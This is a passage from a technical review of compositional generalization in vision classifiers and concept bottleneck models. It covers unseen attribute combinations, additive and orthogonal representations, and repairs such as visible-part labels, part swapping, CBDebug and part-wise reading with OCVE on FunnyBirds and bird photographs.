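Some unseen combinations are much closer to the training data than others. Camposampiero and colleagues describe this with a similarity index, *c*. Each image has *I* attributes, such as size, shape and colour. In a test with index *c*, every test image shares at least *c* attribute values with some training image. No training image shares more than *I* − 1 values with it, because a test image that shared all *I* values would not show a new combination.

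With three attributes, the index works like this for a test image of a small blue cube:

| *c* | Missing from training | A closest training object | Values shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | nothing | small blue cube | 3 |
| 2 | small blue cubes | small blue sphere | 2 |
| 1 | all small cubes, all small blue objects and all blue cubes | small red sphere | 1 |
| 0 | all small objects, all cubes and all blue objects | large red sphere | 0 |

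The index *c* is a minimum, so a test with *c* = 1 also contains easier cases. For example, a small red cube shares two values with a small red sphere.

The step from *c* = 2 to *c* = 1 matters because a network may learn a single feature for "small cube" instead of learning size and shape separately. At *c* = 2 this feature still works on a small blue cube, because the training images include small red cubes. At *c* = 1 the training images include no small cubes, so only a network that represents size and shape separately can succeed.

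Camposampiero and colleagues trained more than 5,000 vision models on six datasets, which range from simple rendered shapes to real photographs and have three to six labelled attributes. All of the models failed on new values (*c* = 0), and nearly all were perfect on familiar combinations (*c* = *I*). In between, accuracy mostly rose with *c*. The amount of training data and the number of combinations in it stayed the same, so the rise must come from the similarity between training and test images. On two of the datasets, most models scored close to 100% at every *c* from 2 upwards but struggled at *c* = 1.

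A model had to get every attribute of an image right to score on it, so one that reads each of six attributes correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors, would score only 53%. Even by this standard, a ResNet-18, a common convolutional network, did very poorly on unseen combinations, scoring between 11% and 42% on four of the datasets. Giving each attribute its own network raised this to between 47% and 76%. A later section covers this approach and the more efficient Attribute Invariant Networks. Training for up to 240 times as many steps made little difference, and models pretrained on ImageNet generally did worse than models trained from scratch.

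### Where the bird tests fall on this scale

Each altered bird in SUB differs from a known species in one intended feature, so it is about as close to the training data as a new combination can be. Every concept model that Bader and colleagues tested still missed the new feature more than half the time.

The held-out FunnyBirds classes are a little further from the familiar classes than the held-out traffic signs are. Ngo and colleagues ensured only that every part variant still occurred somewhere in training. This guarantees that each held-out bird shares at least one of its five parts with a familiar class, but most share more. If the classes are random draws from the 2,592 possible birds, about 28% of the held-out ones share four parts with their nearest familiar class, 67% share three and 5% share two. Nearly every held-out traffic sign shares four of its five properties with some other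 sign.

These tests are therefore towards the easy end of the scale, so their difficulty does not explain why concept models did so badly. A likelier reason is that the models saw so few combinations in training. Camposampiero and colleagues trained their models on roughly half of all combinations, whereas the forty familiar FunnyBirds classes make up 1.5% of the possible birds.

### More variety or more images?

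Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, directly varied the number of combinations seen in training. They used two concepts at a time, such as shape and colour, with *n* values each, which gives *n*² combinations. Each value appeared in *k* of the training combinations. With four shapes, four colours and *k* = 2, for example, a network trains on 8 of the 16 combinations and is tested on the other 8. They trained ResNet-50 networks from scratch on five datasets and kept the version of each network that did best on the unseen combinations. This choice favours the networks, since a developer normally has no images of those combinations to use for selection.

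With three values per concept and *k* = 2, the networks were nearly perfect on the six familiar combinations and much worse on the other three. On coloured handwritten digits, accuracy for the digit fell by about 78%, but in every dataset accuracy for at least one concept fell by no more than 17%. This unevenness fits the earlier experiments with the torus and the icosphere, in which networks learned one of two correlated shapes well at the expense of the other.

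Uselis and colleagues then tested whether more images would help. They kept three values per concept, set *k* to 1 and enlarged the training set fourfold, to 30,000 images for two of the datasets. For two other datasets, they used as many as 120,000. Accuracy on unseen combinations remained 60–80% below accuracy on familiar ones.

The result for *k* = 1 is not very surprising, because every red object might be a square and every blue one a circle. As in the toy example of beaks and wings, more images of the same combinations cannot separate color from shape. The experiment shows that more images do not make up for a complete lack of variety, but it does not show how much they help once each value appears in several combinations.

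The evidence for variety itself is stronger. Accuracy on unseen combinations improved when Uselis and colleagues raised *n* while leaving out one combination per value and keeping the size of the training set fixed. It also improved when they fixed *n* and raised *k*. They describe three stages:

| Share of combinations in training | Can a probe read each concept? | Accuracy on unseen combinations |
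|---|---|---|
| Up to 10% | Less than 80% of the time | About chance |
| 25–75% | Yes | 60–80% |
| Above 75% | Yes | Above 90% on most datasets |

The probe in the middle column was trained on examples of every combination, including those missing from the network's training data. In the second stage, then, the network's features contain the information about a new combination, but its output layer, trained only on familiar combinations, often decodes that information incorrectly. The multimodal models that encoded an animal's altered leg count but reported the usual one had a similar problem.

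The percentages are hard to apply to FunnyBirds. The forty familiar classes include only 1.5% of all five-part combinations, which would put them in the first stage, but forty classes chosen at random include about half of all wing-tail pairs, which would put them in the second. A network can also infer the tail from the beak, eyes and feet, so covering more wing-tail pairs removes only one of several shortcuts.

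### Representations that add up

The networks that saw the most varied combinations had also organized their features in a simple way. The representation *z* of a combination was close to the sum of one vector for each concept value. For a bird, this would mean

*z*(yellow crown, striped wing) ≈ *u*(yellow crown) + *v*(striped wing).

If such sums are exact, three combinations are enough to work out a fourth:

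*z*(yellow, striped) = *z*(yellow, plain) + *z*(black, striped) − *z*(black, plain).

Uselis and colleagues prove that a linear classifier can then learn to recognize all unseen combinations from only two combinations per value. These combinations must also connect all the values. Suppose that black and yellow crowns occur only with plain and striped wings, and red and blue crowns only with spotted and barred wings. Each value appears in two combinations, but a classifier could still use the wing to tell black and yellow crowns from red and blue ones.

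Large pretrained networks have this structure only in part. Uselis and colleagues tested CLIP and DINO, a family of networks that learn from images without labels. They estimated a vector for each concept value from two combinations, then used these vectors to classify the remaining combinations. In every dataset, the best network exceeded 90% on at least one concept, but no network came close to getting every concept right. CLIP was best at colours, while DINOv2 was best at shape, size and orientation. All the pretrained networks did better than a network trained from scratch, but they still improved when the classifier on top learned from more varied combinations.

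### Must the representations be sums at right angles?

Sums help, but a network might also be able to recombine concepts in some other way. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, prove that it cannot, given a demanding definition of success. They consider a fixed network that turns images into vectors, and a linear classifier that learns to read the concepts from those vectors using some permitted set of combinations. Their definition has three requirements:

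- **Divisibility:** for every combination of concept values, the classifier assigns some region of the vector space to exactly that combination.
- **Transferability:** whichever permitted set the classifier learns from, it gets every combination right.
- **Stability:** classifiers that learn from different permitted sets give the same probabilities for every image.

Divisibility follows from transferability, but Uselis and colleagues list it separately because it shows that the representation needs at least one dimension per concept, however many values each concept has.

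The main proof covers *m* concepts with two values each and classifiers trained by gradient descent on the usual cross-entropy loss. The permitted sets can be all those with 2^(*m*−1) + 1 combinations, just over half of the total. Alternatively, they can be the much smaller sets that contain one combination and the *m* others that differ from it in a single concept. In both cases, the three requirements force the representation of every combination to be a sum,

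*z*(*c*₁, …, *c*ₘ) = *u*₁(*c*₁) + … + *u*ₘ(*c*ₘ),

and they force the shift caused by changing one concept, *uᵢ*(1) − *uᵢ*(0), to be at right angles to the shift caused by changing any other.

The proof relies on gradient descent tending towards the boundary with the widest margin between two groups of points. If this boundary must stay the same whichever permitted set the classifier learns from, every combination has to lie exactly on the edge of the margin. Changing the wing then leaves a bird at the same distance from the boundary between black and yellow crowns, so it moves the bird parallel to that boundary. Changing the crown moves the bird at right angles to the boundary, so the two shifts are at right angles to each other.

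### Two concepts in the plane

Suppose a bird with a black crown and a plain wing is at the point (0, 0), and a yellow crown adds the vector (4, 0). With two concepts, both rules permit any three of the four combinations, so suppose training omits the black crown with a striped wing. The crown classifier is then trained on the bird at (0, 0) and two yellow-crowned birds to its right. In each case below, the nearest yellow-crowned bird is at (4, 0), so the widest-margin boundary is the vertical line *x* = 2.

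| A striped wing adds | Angle to the crown's shift | Position of the missing bird | Crown reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 3) | 90° | (0, 3) | black (right) |
| (1, 3) | 72° | (1, 3) | black (right) |
| (3, 1) | 18° | (3, 1) | yellow (wrong) |

In the last row, a striped wing moves the representation in almost the same direction as a yellow crown does, so the classifier mistakes one for the other. The representations still add up exactly, and a linear classifier could get all four birds right with the line *x* − 3*y* = 2, but training on three of the birds doesn't lead to that line.

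The middle row shows that approximate right angles can be enough for accuracy. With a striped wing at (1, 3), the classifier gets both concepts right whichever bird is missing. But its crown boundary changes from *x* = 2 to 3*x* − *y* = 6 if the missing bird is the one with a yellow crown and a striped wing. The probabilities change too, which violates stability. Exact right angles are therefore necessary for stability but not for accuracy, and Uselis and colleagues call stability an idealization. In practice, it is more useful to ask how far a network can depart from right angles before it starts to make mistakes.

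For concept bottleneck models (CBMs), the proof also describes a goal more than it predicts what they will do, because it treats the network that produces the vectors as fixed. A CBM's concept predictor learns its features from the same limited combinations as its output layer, and nothing guarantees that the features of a bird with a new combination of concepts will match the sum.

### How closely real models fit

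Uselis and colleagues measured both properties in networks from the CLIP, SigLIP and DINO families. They estimated a vector for each concept value by averaging over all images with that value, then checked how much of the variation between images the sums of these vectors explained. The sums explained 0.4–0.6 of the variation, compared with 0.12–0.42 for a random baseline. The shifts for different concepts had an average cosine of 0.09–0.12, or an angle of about 83–85°. In an untrained network the average was 0.32, or about 71°.

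The networks' concept directions are thus much closer to being at right angles than their representations are to being exact sums of concept vectors. This partial fit is consistent with the middling scores of CLIP-like models on SUB, although the explained share was measured on other datasets.

They also trained linear probes on 10% of the combinations in three datasets and tested them on combinations left out of training. Networks whose representations were closer to sums recognized the new combinations more accurately. This held across many versions of CLIP, SigLIP and DINO, and for training sets of very different sizes. But the networks also differ in size and training data, so the correlation does not show that making a network's representations more additive would improve it.

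### Concepts extracted after training

Researchers who look for concept vectors inside ordinary networks typically score an image by how closely its representation aligns with a vector. Stein, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Compositionality in Concept Learning*, showed that such vectors can identify single concepts but fail to combine. They used principal component analysis, which finds the main directions of variation in data, to extract vectors for "white birds" and "small birds" from CLIP's representations of CUB photographs. Each vector picked out matching photographs, but their sum did not pick out small white birds.

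Stein and colleagues use a toy example with red and blue cubes and spheres to show a problem that checking concepts one at a time cannot reveal. Each of the four concept vectors can perfectly separate the images that have its concept from those that don't, but the sum of the "red" and "blue" vectors may point to red spheres.

The problem was at least partly in how the concepts were extracted, because vectors combined much better when Stein and colleagues averaged CLIP's representations over all images with a known concept. Vectors for different attributes, such as a colour and a shape, were also roughly at right angles, while vectors for two colours were not. Their method, Compositional Concept Extraction, builds in this pattern. It searches for a small subspace in which the images fall into clear clusters and treats each cluster's centre as a concept. It then removes that subspace from the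 data and repeats the search, which ensures that concepts from different rounds are at right angles.

The remedy worked well on simple objects and much less well on birds. Stein and colleagues tested how accurately the scores for two single concepts predicted their combination, with 1 as a perfect result:

| Source of the concept vectors | Rendered objects | CUB birds |
|---|---|---|
| Averages over labelled images | 1.000 | 0.808 |
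| Principal component analysis | 0.981 | 0.663 |
| Compositional Concept Extraction | 1.000 | 0.648 |

On the bird data, the new method's vectors were closer to the labelled averages than any earlier method's, with a cosine similarity of 0.77 against 0.72 for the next best. However, they predicted combinations slightly less accurately than principal component analysis did. The test measures whether vectors add up, which is easier than handling a combination withheld from training.

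### More concepts than dimensions

Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, did withhold combinations. They studied networks that store more concepts than they have dimensions, which is possible if only a few concepts are present at a time. The concept vectors in such a network can't all be at right angles to one another. Each representation is still a sum of concept vectors, but a linear probe may not be able to recover the concepts from it. For example, if 100 of a million concepts are present at once, theory suggests that about 920 dimensions are enough for a nonlinear method and that a linear one needs about 20,000.

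The paper's smallest example has three concepts in two dimensions. In training, the first concept occurs only with the second, and the second also occurs with the third. The test pairs the first with the third. A probe for the first concept can do well in training by partly tracking the second. This is the same co-occurrence shortcut as before, but in a concept extracted after training.

In larger simulations, Barin-Pacela and colleagues compared linear probes with two nonlinear approaches. For each input, sparse coding runs a separate search for the few concept vectors that add up to the input's representation. A sparse autoencoder, a popular tool for finding concepts in language models, trains a network to identify those concepts in one step and learns the vectors during training. When sparse coding used the true concept vectors, it was about 97% accurate on new combinations at every size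 tested, from 50 to 10,000 concepts. When it had to learn the vectors, it reached 92% with up to 500 concepts, compared with 83% for a linear probe, but it was less accurate than the probe in larger simulations. Sparse autoencoders had no consistent advantage over the probe at any size.

The autoencoders failed mainly because they had learned the wrong vectors. When Barin-Pacela and colleagues kept an autoencoder's vectors but replaced its one-step guess with the slower search, the results hardly improved. They also ran sparse coding on two real language models, but only on familiar kinds of text, because no public benchmark withholds known combinations of concepts in natural language.

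### Predicting failures from angles

If only some pairs of concepts point in similar directions, the angles between them might predict which combinations will cause trouble. Lu, Zhang and colleagues tested this idea on language models in *Adversarial Concept Search* (2026). They estimated vectors for single concepts and computed how much the vectors in each combination overlap. For two concepts with one vector each, their measure is half the absolute cosine of the angle between the vectors.

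Lu and colleagues used two-step questions, such as the birth year of the author of *1984*, and kept only those for which the model could answer each step separately, so any failure had to come from combining the steps. They measured the overlap between two vectors, one from each of the simpler questions, without using the model's response to the combined question. For Llama-3.2-3B, they grouped the questions by overlap and found a correlation of −0.855 between a group's overlap and its accuracy. Grouping averages out much of the noise, so overlap predicts the result for a single question less reliably than it predicts a group's accuracy.

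The same measure predicted which facts a model would fail to recall in another language, using the fact's vector in English and a set of directions typical of the other language. It beat the baseline in every language for two Llama models, and in every language except Chinese for Qwen2.5-14B, possibly because that model learned many facts directly in Chinese and doesn't need to combine them with a language. The method still requires some testing, since Lu and colleagues used a tenth of the data to choose which layer to take the vectors from.

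In a bird classifier, the same measure would flag a crown colour and a wing pattern whose vectors nearly coincide. It would probably miss some pairs in a concept embedding model, because the earlier experiment with coloured digits showed that such a model's vectors do not always reveal which concepts occurred together in training.

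## Do better labels, more varied data or different losses repair the problem?

Learned concepts recombine best when the training data contain many combinations, but photographs can't supply combinations that no existing species has. Changing the labels, the images or the loss is often easier than changing the network's architecture. Researchers have tested only a few of these repairs on unseen combinations and have judged most of the others by proxies, such as how strongly a concept score depends on the rest of the image.

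### Labels only for visible parts

Class-level labels rewarded the four FunnyBirds models that read the whole image for predicting parts that were not in the picture. Ngo and colleagues removed this incentive by counting a part towards the concept loss only if it covered at least 15 pixels of the image. They also added a part detector, a separate network that locates parts without identifying their variants. If the detector did not find a part, the model gave no reading for it.

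With both changes, certified risk on the ten new classes fell from 93% to 60% for the joint CBM, from 94% to 72% for the CEM, from 79% to 40% for the prototype model and from 33% to 5.6% for the separate whole-image readers. Ngo and colleagues also tried each change alone:

| Model | Neither | Detector only | Visible-part labels only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint CBM | 88.8% | 82.4% | 72.1% | 60.1% |
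| CEM | 92.5% | 86.3% | 80.8% | 71.7% |
| Prototype model | 75.0% | 58.0% | 57.5% | 39.7% |
| Whole-image readers | 27.6% | 13.0% | 16.3% | 5.6% |

The first column is lower than the original figures because it comes from new training runs, so the repair does not explain four or five points of the joint CBM's drop from 93% to 60%. Of the remaining 29 points, the labels account for 17 to 22 and the detector for the other 6 to 12, depending on which change is counted first. The labels also matter more than the detector for the CEM. For the whole-image readers, the detector accounts for 11 to 15 of the 22 points, slightly more than the labels. The prototype model's shares are less clear because its first figure also lacks a confidence threshold that the other three include.

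For every 100 pictures of new birds, the joint CBM's wrong certificates fell from about 44 to 22, and its right ones rose from 6 to 14. The whole-image readers' wrong certificates fell from 11 to 3, and their right ones rose from 30 to 46.

Visible-part labels probably fall short because they no longer require a network to guess hidden parts, but still don't require it to look at each visible one. When both the beak and the wing are visible, a network can still predict the wing from the beak and be right on every familiar bird. With visible-part labels, the joint CBM identified 42% of the visible tails on new birds, up from 26%. The whole-image readers identified 73%. They are five separate networks, so the one that learns the tail doesn't share its features with the networks for the other parts.

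Even with the detector, the whole-image readers sometimes give an answer when they should abstain. Ngo and colleagues painted one part grey in images where the remaining parts fitted at least two classes, so a model should have given no answer. The readers with both changes still issued certificates for 30.5% of these images, compared with 33.3% for readers with the detector and class-level labels. The grey patch keeps the part's outline, which may lead the detector to report the part as present.

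### Image-level labels for real birds

For photographs, the nearest equivalent is CUB's image-level labels. Training on them made Bader and colleagues' models slightly better at telling new features from old ones on SUB. Ngo and colleagues saw a similar gain when they reran SUB. Their joint reader scored the substituted value above the usual one in 52.3% of images after training on image-level labels, compared with 44.4% after training on class-level labels. They give no matching figure for real photographs, so some of the gain could come from a weaker preference for the usual value in any picture.

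Image-level labels made it harder to recognize new species. When a joint reader had to choose among 50 species left out of training, it got 40% right with image-level labels and 48% with class-level labels. One likely reason is that the table describing the new species averages judgements from many annotators over many photographs. Class-level labels resemble those averages more closely than one worker's judgement of one photograph does. A developer may therefore have to choose between labels that describe the individual photograph and labels that match the table.

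### Erasing parts, swapping them and training for longer

Ngo and colleagues also tried to repair the joint CBM by changing its training images. In one version they erased random parts and ignored the concept loss for those parts. In another they replaced a part with one cut from a bird of another class. They also trained the model for 30 epochs (passes through the training data) instead of 5. The figures below are for new classes, and the last column is calculated from the two before it.

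| Joint CBM | Certified risk | Coverage | Right certificates per 100 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.3% | 46% | 3 |
| Part erasure | 92.8% | 43% | 3 |
| Part swapping | 70.6% | 35% | 10 |
| 30 epochs, with detector | 91.3% | 38% | 3 |
| Visible-part labels, with detector | 60.1% | 36% | 14 |

Ngo and colleagues do not explain why swapping helped and erasure didn't, but the toy example of beaks and wings suggests a reason. In that example, the model predicts a striped wing when *αw* + *βb* is positive, where *w* stands for the wing and *b* for the beak. Its predictions are correct for unseen birds only if *α* is larger than *β*.

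- **Erasing the beak** sets *b* to 0. The score becomes *αw*, which is right whenever *α* is positive, however large *β* is.
- **Swapping in the other beak** sets *b* to −*w*. The score becomes (*α* − *β*)*w*, which is right only if *α* is larger than *β*.

Erasing the beak trains the network to work without it, but adds no birds on which the beak is misleading. The network can still infer the wing from a FunnyBird's three other parts. Many FunnyBirds training images also lack a part already, so erasure adds little new. Swapping parts produces birds on which the usual inference is wrong, and if the pasted part keeps its own label, training penalizes the network for making that inference.

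Seven in ten certificates were still wrong after swapping. A swap changes one part and leaves the other four in a familiar combination, but many of the held-out birds probably differ from every familiar bird in two or more parts. The network may also learn to recognize a pasted part by its edges, and so look closely only at parts that seem out of place.

Longer training made the problem worse. With the detector, the joint CBM's certified risk rose from 82.4% after 5 epochs to 91.3% after 30. Without it, the risk rose from 88.8% to 94.4%. Accuracy on complete familiar birds improved from 93.4% to 94.7% over the same period, so a developer who watched only that number would have kept training. The CEM's certified risk fell slightly, from 93.8% to 91.1%, but the model issued many more certificates, and the number of wrong ones per 100 images rose from about 43 to 54. With visible-part labels,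 longer training helped the joint CBM identify more of the visible tails (50% instead of 42%), but its certified risk still rose from 60% to 63%.

### More combinations in training

Raman and colleagues studied variety by deleting combinations of concepts from three training sets, CUB, COCO and a set of generated images with eight shapes, keeping between 25% and 100% of the combinations. Their swapping measure, which compares a concept's scores on images that share its value, fell as they kept more combinations. With half of them, it had already fallen to 0.06 on the generated images and 0.14 on both CUB and COCO.

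This is a proxy, and because deleting a combination also deletes its images, the models that saw more variety also saw more images. Uselis and colleagues held the size of the training set fixed, so their experiments are better evidence that variety itself helps.

The result for CUB also shows that a low value guarantees little. Models trained on all of CUB are at the favourable end of this scale because they have seen every combination in the dataset, but they did badly on both the masking test and SUB. Even the whole dataset has very little variety, with only one combination of class-level labels per species.

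### Generated counterfactual images

A developer can also use an image generator to create the missing combinations as counterfactual images, which change a chosen feature of a real image and leave the rest as it was. For example, a counterfactual image might show the same bird with a different wing. If the generator works and the labels are right, these images do what part swapping does, without the visible cuts.

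Most of this work so far concerns ordinary classifiers. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) combines counterfactual images with feedback from a teacher to remove misleading cues, and reports better results than alternative methods on five datasets.

*Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) comes close to testing an unseen combination. It uses photographs of fireboats and lifeboats, which a classifier trained on the unfiltered photographs told apart with at least 99.6% accuracy. To create a harmful shortcut, the researchers used an automatic feature detector to filter the training photographs, keeping only fireboats with a water jet and lifeboats without one. The test photographs still include fireboats without a jet. However, the test measures whether the classifier names the right boat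 and does not involve a list of concepts that a user could inspect.

There appears to be no published test on withheld combinations of a concept bottleneck model trained on generated counterfactual images, or on a training set in which a generator has decorrelated the concepts. Part swapping in FunnyBirds is the closest experiment. The generator would also have to be good at drawing unfamiliar combinations, and the one used for SUB needed special guidance to do so. If it drew an ordinary Blue Jay and the image was labelled "yellow crown", training on that image would reinforce the shortcut.

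### Weight decay, adversarial training and stopping early

Two general remedies for unreliable networks are weight decay, which penalizes large weights, and adversarial training, which includes images with small changes chosen to mislead the network. Raman and colleagues tried both on generated images with two independent shapes and measured how far an adversarial change outside a concept's region could move that concept's score.

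Weight decay brought the sensitivity below 0.6, to 0.5, only when it was strong enough to reduce accuracy. Adversarial training left the sensitivity between 0.6 and 0.9, and raised it in the shallower networks. Stopping training early did not help either. Networks trained for 30 epochs or more had perfect concept accuracy but a sensitivity of at least 0.9, and no shorter run combined perfect accuracy with low sensitivity.

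These experiments provide little evidence about co-occurrence shortcuts. The two shapes were independent, so the training data contained every combination and offered no shortcut. The toy example also gives a reason to expect little from weight decay when parts are correlated. The smallest weights that give a fixed total *α* + *β* are equal, and with *α* = *β* the score for an unseen bird is exactly zero.

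### Losses that push concepts apart

Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou (2023), in *Auxiliary Losses for Learning Generalizable Concept-based Models*, proposed a concept orthogonal loss that arranges images in the network's last shared layer according to their concepts. Let *q*ᵢ be the vector for image *i* in that layer. For each concept, the loss compares pairs of images by the cosine of the angle between their vectors. It adds up the cosines of pairs with the same concept value as *d*₁ and those of pairs with different values as *d*₂, and then minimizes

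(1 − *d*₁) + λ|*d*₂|.

Images that share a value should therefore point in the same direction, and images that differ should be at right angles.

On ordinary test images, adding this loss to their model raised label accuracy from 83.6% to 84.1% on CUB and from 96.6% to 97.0% on a dataset of animals. They also report better accuracy than earlier models under three kinds of distribution shift. These numbers measure accuracy on the final label, so they do not show that the model predicts each concept from its own evidence.

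The loss cannot separate two concepts that always occur together. If every red beak comes with a striped wing, the pairs of birds with the same beak are exactly the pairs with the same wing. The beak and the wing then contribute identical terms to *d*₁ and *d*₂, and the network can satisfy both by using the beak alone. Any loss that uses only the images and their concept labels has this problem, because the two concepts have the same label on every training image.

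Another approach limits what each concept's representation may contain. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) introduced the Minimal CBM, in which an additional part of the model has to predict each concept's representation from that concept's value alone. This discourages the representation from carrying other information. But a wing score copied from the beak still meets this requirement on familiar birds, because it matches the wing label perfectly.

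Alshami and colleagues tested this approach on unseen combinations by including a Minimal CBM among the six models they ran on SUB. It predicted the new feature in 32.9% of cases and correctly left out the old one in 58.9%. These rates add up to 91.8%, compared with 89.4% for their standard CBM, while a model whose predictions don't depend on the picture would score about 100%. The Minimal CBM's results varied widely between training runs, so the small difference between the two CBMs is not meaningful.

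The same comparison shows that stopping leakage is not enough. Three of the six models pass only yes-or-no concept values to the label predictor, and Alshami and colleagues measured almost no leakage in them. These three models' sums on SUB were 82–86%, lower than the standard CBM's. The general-purpose losses that Bortolotti and colleagues tried did not remove reasoning shortcuts either.

### Losses that tell the model where to look

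A loss can use more than concept labels if someone has marked where each concept appears. *What Truly Grounds a Concept?* presents a model that computes a map of evidence for each concept and averages the map to get the concept score. Three additional losses shape these maps during training:

- The features inside the marked region have to match that concept's detector better than any other concept's.
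- The map should be positive inside the region and negative outside it.
- Covering the region should lower the score more than covering another part of similar size.

With the architecture unchanged, these losses increased how often the strongest evidence lay in or near the right region from 18% to 98% on CUB, from 33% to nearly 100% on FunnyBirds and from 65% to nearly 100% on CelebA. Classification accuracy hardly changed. Marking regions on just 5% of the training images raised the rate by 29 to 65 percentage points across six datasets, so the method needs much less annotation than it first appears to.

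The measure is lenient, since on most of the datasets a hit requires only that a 90-pixel window around the strongest point, in an image 224 pixels wide, touch the region. It is also computed from the maps that the losses train directly. A map can highlight the wing while the features there carry information from the beak, because the underlying network is a transformer, which mixes information from across the image.

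The third loss was meant to address this problem, and its results are more informative. Without it, covering a concept's region lowered the score by an average of 0.10 to 0.84 standard deviations, depending on the dataset. With it, the average drop was 0.20 to 3.26. Covering other regions lowered the score by at most 0.21, with or without the loss. The third loss therefore made the scores depend more on the right region, though on some datasets the dependence was still weak.

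These experiments used all 50 FunnyBirds classes for training, so they do not show how the model handles a new combination. A network could learn to report a wing only when one is visible, but still infer which wing it is from the rest of the bird. Holding out ten classes, as Ngo and colleagues did, would show whether this happens.

### Removing concepts and retraining

When a concept is itself the misleading cue, a person can delete it from the model. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2025) reports that deletion alone is unreliable and introduces a retraining method called CBDebug.

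A user first marks the unwanted concepts, such as "beach" in a model that should tell waterbirds from landbirds. The method records how strongly each training image shows those concepts. It then shuffles the labels to create a second dataset in which concept and label are unrelated, and trains a classifier to estimate the probability *η* that a given pairing of concept scores and label comes from the shuffled data. Each image gets the weight

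*u* = *η* / (1 − *η*).

Suppose half the birds are waterbirds and 90% of each kind appear on the matching background. Waterbirds on water make up 45% of the images but would make up 25% if the backgrounds were shuffled, so their weight is 0.25/0.45, or about 0.56. Waterbirds on land make up 5%, so their weight is 0.25/0.05 = 5. With these weights, the background no longer predicts the label. CBDebug also mixes pictures of the unwanted concepts into low-weight images and then retrains the model.

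Enouen and Galhotra had six people mark concepts in two kinds of model. PIP-Net's concepts are typical image patches, while the post-hoc CBM's are phrases that CLIP scores. The table gives the lowest accuracy on Waterbirds for any combination of bird and background.

| Model | Original | Concepts removed | Removed, ordinary retraining | CBDebug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIP-Net | 71.9% | 74.4% | 72.5% | 79.4% |
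| Post-hoc CBM | 25.8% | 13.9% | 33.2% | 51.9% |

After ordinary retraining, new background concepts, such as "water" and "bamboo", replaced the deleted ones. CBDebug mostly replaced the deleted concepts with features of the birds. The post-hoc CBM's result is uncertain because its standard deviation between sessions was 16 points. When a language model, rather than a person, chose the unwanted concepts, CBDebug raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 8.7% to 51.3%, but average accuracy fell from 76.2% to 68.7%.

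Worst-group accuracy is a proxy for performance on unseen combinations, because the worst group may be rare in the training data rather than absent. The difference matters for reweighting, which gives more influence to rare exceptions, such as waterbirds on land. If the training data contain no exceptions, there are no images to upweight, and only the mixed pictures can supply the missing combination.

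In the post-hoc CBM, Enouen and Galhotra retrained only the layer that turns concepts into labels, so the method did not change how the remaining concepts were scored. A user can also delete "beach", but a bird classifier needs both the beak and the wing concepts. Even if "red beak" were deleted from the list, the network could still use the red beak in the picture to predict the wing.

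## Does reading each concept from its own part of the image repair it?

The most direct way to stop a network from inferring the wing from the beak is to show it a picture without the beak. Ngo and colleagues built OCVE ("ontology-coded verifiable explanations") on this principle. It makes very few errors on new combinations of FunnyBirds parts but many more on photographs.

### From image to certificate

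OCVE processes a FunnyBird in four steps.

1. **Find the parts.** A part detector, like the one added to the other models, marks the pixels of the beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings. If it marks fewer than 15 pixels for a part, OCVE reports that part as "not seen".
2. **Cut them out.** For each part it found, OCVE takes the rectangle around the marked pixels, paints everything else in it grey and resizes the crop to 96 by 96 pixels.
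3. **Read each crop.** Each part has its own small network, which names the variant from the crop alone. The network can also answer "absent" if the crop does not really show the part. An "absent" answer or a reading with low confidence counts as "not seen".
4. **Consult the table.** OCVE issues a certificate if exactly one class fits all the readings, and otherwise abstains.

One test image shows a class 3 bird without its tail. OCVE reported the tail as not seen, and its other four readings matched both class 3 and class 22, so it abstained. The joint CBM gave a reading for the tail anyway and certified class 22.

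The detector receives the whole image, so the shapes of its masks could still carry clues about the rest of the bird. To check this, Ngo and colleagues trained a network to predict the other parts from one part's mask. The network did no better than a guess based on how often the parts occur together.

### Half the new birds, almost no errors

On the ten FunnyBirds classes left out of training, OCVE certified 52% of the images, and 0.4% of those certificates were wrong (14 of 3,274). Its readers identified each kind of part correctly at least 98% of the time, including the tail, which the joint CBM got right in 26% of images.

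Many of the test birds lack parts, so even perfect readings of the visible parts would single out a class in only about two thirds of the images. Coverage of 52% is therefore better than it sounds. On complete birds, OCVE certified 74%.

OCVE also usually abstained when a part needed to identify the class was hidden. It issued a certificate for only 2.3% of these images, compared with 30.5% for the whole-image readers with visible-part labels and the detector. OCVE's advantage was in selecting which answers to certify. Those readers were slightly more accurate than OCVE when every new bird had to be assigned to one of the fifty classes (69.8% against 67.7%), but 5.6% of their certificates were wrong.

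### How much of the surroundings a reader can have

Ngo and colleagues then gave the readers progressively more of the image. All of these figures except the 33.0% come from a second training run. "Square" means a crop with nothing painted over.

| What each reader receives | Certified risk | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| The part alone, on grey | 0.5% | 52% |
| Square the size of the part | 1.0% | 51% |
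| Square twice that size | 0.7% | 52% |
| Square three times that size | 0.8% | 51% |
| The same square, off centre | 1.2% | 51% |
| Whole image | 33.0% | 32% |
| Whole image, visible-part labels and detector | 5.6% | 49% |

The jump from 0.8% to 33% exaggerates the effect of the wider view, because the readers in the 33% row also learned to predict hidden parts and had no detector. The last row removes both differences, and the whole image still gives seven times the risk of the largest centred square.

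The largest squares contain 2.7 other parts on average, which the readers could have used as shortcuts. The tail, for example, appears in 99% of the large wing crops. But when the researchers painted the tail grey, the share of readings that named the wing usually paired with that tail changed by only 0.1 percentage points.

Several obvious explanations for the low risk turned out to be wrong:

- **Separate networks.** A single network that read all five crops one at a time had a risk of 0.9%.
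- **Magnification.** Cropping enlarges small parts, but readers that received each part at its original size and position, with the rest of the image grey, had a risk of 0.9% for the smallest window and 1.1% for the largest.
- **Centring.** Moving the part away from the middle of the crop made little difference.

In the successful versions, each reader trains on a limited window around its part and processes that window separately. Ngo and colleagues suggest that such a reader may learn what the part looks like instead of what surrounds it, but they have not established why these versions succeed. The window matters more during training than in use, since readers trained on whole images still had a risk of 4.5% when they received windows at test time. The window may cut off neighbouring parts at different places in different images, which would make them less dependable cues than the part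 in the middle, but no experiment has tested this.

### Cropping before or after the network

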